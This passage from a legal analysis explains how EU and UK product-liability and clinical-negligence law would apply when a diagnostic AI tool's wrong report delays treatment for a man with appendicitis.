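Breaking the MDR or the AI Act can lead the court to presume a defect, though it does not automatically make the maker liable. The presumption applies only if the broken rule protects against the harm that occurred. Failing to reduce a known risk of wrong reports would count. Failing to tell the man that he was talking to an AI probably would not, because that duty has little to do with appendicitis.

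The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function. The AI Act will require this function in high-risk medical AI, but under the May 2026 agreement that duty starts only in August 2028. The postponement therefore also deprives patients injured before then of a useful argument.

A notified body's certificate is evidence that the tool was reasonably safe, but it does not block a claim against the maker the way FDA premarket approval often does in the United States. Complying with a legal requirement frees the maker from liability only if that compliance caused the defect, which would be rare for an interview tool.

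### The maker's defences

The most disputed defence concerns the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant.

This defence is unlikely to work for hallucinations, because they are well known in the industry. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. The maker could not use the defence, since bottles were already known to have such cracks, even if nobody could find every one. Version A's maker likewise knows that some reports will be wrong, even though it cannot predict which ones.

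The defence might work for a new problem, such as a model that misreads a dialect in a way no researcher had noticed. It would stop working once the problem became discoverable, because Version A stays under its maker's control.

The man's own carelessness can reduce his compensation, for instance if he ignored a clear instruction in the report to go to hospital if the pain moved. Someone else's carelessness does not reduce it, which is very important for Version B. If a defect in the draft and the physician's failure to examine the man both contributed to €500,000 of harm, the maker may have to pay him the full amount even if the physician was 40% to blame. The maker could then try to recover €200,000 from the physician or clinic under national law.

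The maker cannot use its terms of use to limit its liability to an injured person. That person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to sue. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Physicians and hospitals

The directive covers products, not medical care, and leaves other kinds of liability to national law. A patient harmed by Version B's report can therefore sue the physician and the hospital as well, but in most countries must prove they were at fault.

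German physicians must meet the generally recognised standards of their profession. The patient usually has to prove that the physician made an error and that it caused harm, but if the error was gross, the court presumes that it caused the injury. Signing an AI-drafted report that contradicts the interview transcript might be a gross error if the patient was obviously very ill, and an ordinary error otherwise.

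German law also presumes an error when harm comes from a risk that the clinic could fully control, such as faulty equipment. The man's lawyers could argue that Version B counts as equipment. The clinic could answer, perhaps correctly, that nobody fully controls a language model.

Under German law, if a medical record does not mention a necessary examination, the court presumes that the physician did not do it. Fox and colleagues found that AI scribes sometimes invent examinations. A false entry could therefore protect a physician who skipped the examination, unless the patient's lawyers obtained the original AI draft and its edit history.

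Some EU countries make claims against hospitals easier. French public hospitals can be liable without fault for injuries caused by defective equipment they use. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that the old Product Liability Directive allowed this, in the case of a 13-year-old boy burned by a heated mattress during surgery. A French court might extend the rule to diagnostic software. In Sweden, patient insurance covers many avoidable injuries, including some from wrong diagnoses, without proof of fault, so a misdiagnosed patient would probably claim on it before considering a lawsuit.

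### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies and organisations that provide or use high-risk AI to disclose evidence about it. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's wrong output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

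The proposal would have helped Version B's patients less than its name suggests. Its recitals excluded cases in which a person makes the decision and the AI only provides information or advice, on the grounds that harm is easier to trace to a human decision. That exclusion covers cases in which a physician signs a draft diagnosis. The proposal might have helped more if a hospital had used Version A to send patients home without a clinician seeing them.

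The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

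Kokalari's argument does not address compensation, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not entitle injured patients to damages. Kokalari's opponents sometimes overlook how much the new Product Liability Directive already covers. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable, and the directive applies the same principle to Version A. The remaining gaps are mostly careless use of AI by hospitals and other organisations, and harm that the directive does not cover, such as discrimination.

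### Which countries were ready

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. At least four had done so by early December, and several others were going to be late.

| Country | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted on December 16, 2025 |
| Lithuania | Adopted on June 25, 2026, in force from December 9 |
| Croatia | Adopted by July 7, 2026 |
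| Germany | Passed by parliament on October 8, 2026, and published on October 27 |
| Sweden | Parliamentary committee in favour, with a proposed start on January 1, 2027 |
| Austria | Ministry draft only |

The German and Austrian entries come from Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, and the Swedish one from Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In late summer, Reed Smith expected Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

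Germany followed the directive closely. According to slides from BVMed (2026), the German medical device association, the government's bill counts cloud software as a product but excludes the mere content of digital files. Germany also keeps the defence based on scientific knowledge, except for genetically engineered products, whereas Finland plans to continue without it. The previous German law capped a maker's total liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. The directive forbids such caps, which matters for software because one bad update can reach every user on the same day.

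A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on the directive directly against a company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay. A patient in Vienna could therefore have a harder case than one in Munich who used the same tool at the same time.

### Tools already on sale

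The old rules still apply to products that reached the market before December 9, 2026. If Version A went on sale in October 2026, a patient harmed by it in 2027 may have to argue that software is a product, and could not rely on the new presumptions.

A maker that launches before the deadline would probably keep that advantage only until its first major update. Extending the tool to chest pain in 2027, for example, would probably make it a new product under the new law because its purpose and risk would change, while a small bug fix would not. The dates are harder to establish for cloud software, because the maker may change it every week and users never receive a separate copy.

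### The United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the old EU directive and remained in force after Brexit. It makes producers liable without fault if a product is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. However, it defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and does not mention software.

The 1987 Act probably covers software inside an insulin pump as part of the pump. It is much more doubtful that the Act covers a tool the man uses on a website. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal suggested that a disk containing a program is goods but the program alone is not. In a British case in 2021, the Court of Justice held that downloaded software counted as goods under separate EU rules on sales agents. That ruling gives the man an argument, but it does not settle what the 1987 Act means, and Version A is not downloaded.

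| Question | New EU directive | UK's 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is software alone a product? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Who proves the defect and its effect? | The patient, with help from presumptions | The patient |
| Is the maker liable for defects from later updates? | Yes, while it controls the software | Unclear |
| When does the knowledge defence apply? | Nobody could have discovered the defect | A producer of similar products could not be expected to have discovered it |

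If the Act does not apply, the man can sue Version A's maker for negligence, but he has to prove that it was careless. If he paid for the tool, he may also have a claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, which includes being safe. He would not need to prove carelessness for that claim, so it may be his best option. His rights could therefore depend on whether he paid £4 for the tool or used a free version.

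Northern Ireland may end up with different rules. CMS's *Transposition Time* (2025) counts it among the places that still had to adopt the new EU directive.

### Clinical negligence in England

With Version B, the man would have to show that the physician fell below the standard of a responsible body of medical opinion. That opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny, so signing drafts unread would be hard to defend even if many physicians did it. If the physician works for a National Health Service (NHS) hospital, the man sues the NHS trust that runs it, and a state-run scheme pays.

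The man with appendicitis must also show that the delay more likely than not caused his injury. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected a claim by a man whose delayed cancer diagnosis had reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. Under that approach, the man with appendicitis would probably win if there were a 67% probability that the delay caused his injury, and lose if the probability were 44%.

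A hospital could be liable for Version A even though no clinician took part. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading information, even though the receptionist had no medical training. If an NHS trust put Version A on its website and the tool told patients that they could safely wait, a court could apply similar reasoning.

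The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability in 2025, partly because the 1987 Act fits software and AI poorly. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. Its recommendations would need legislation to change the Act, so for now a maker selling Version A in both markets should plan for the stricter EU rules.
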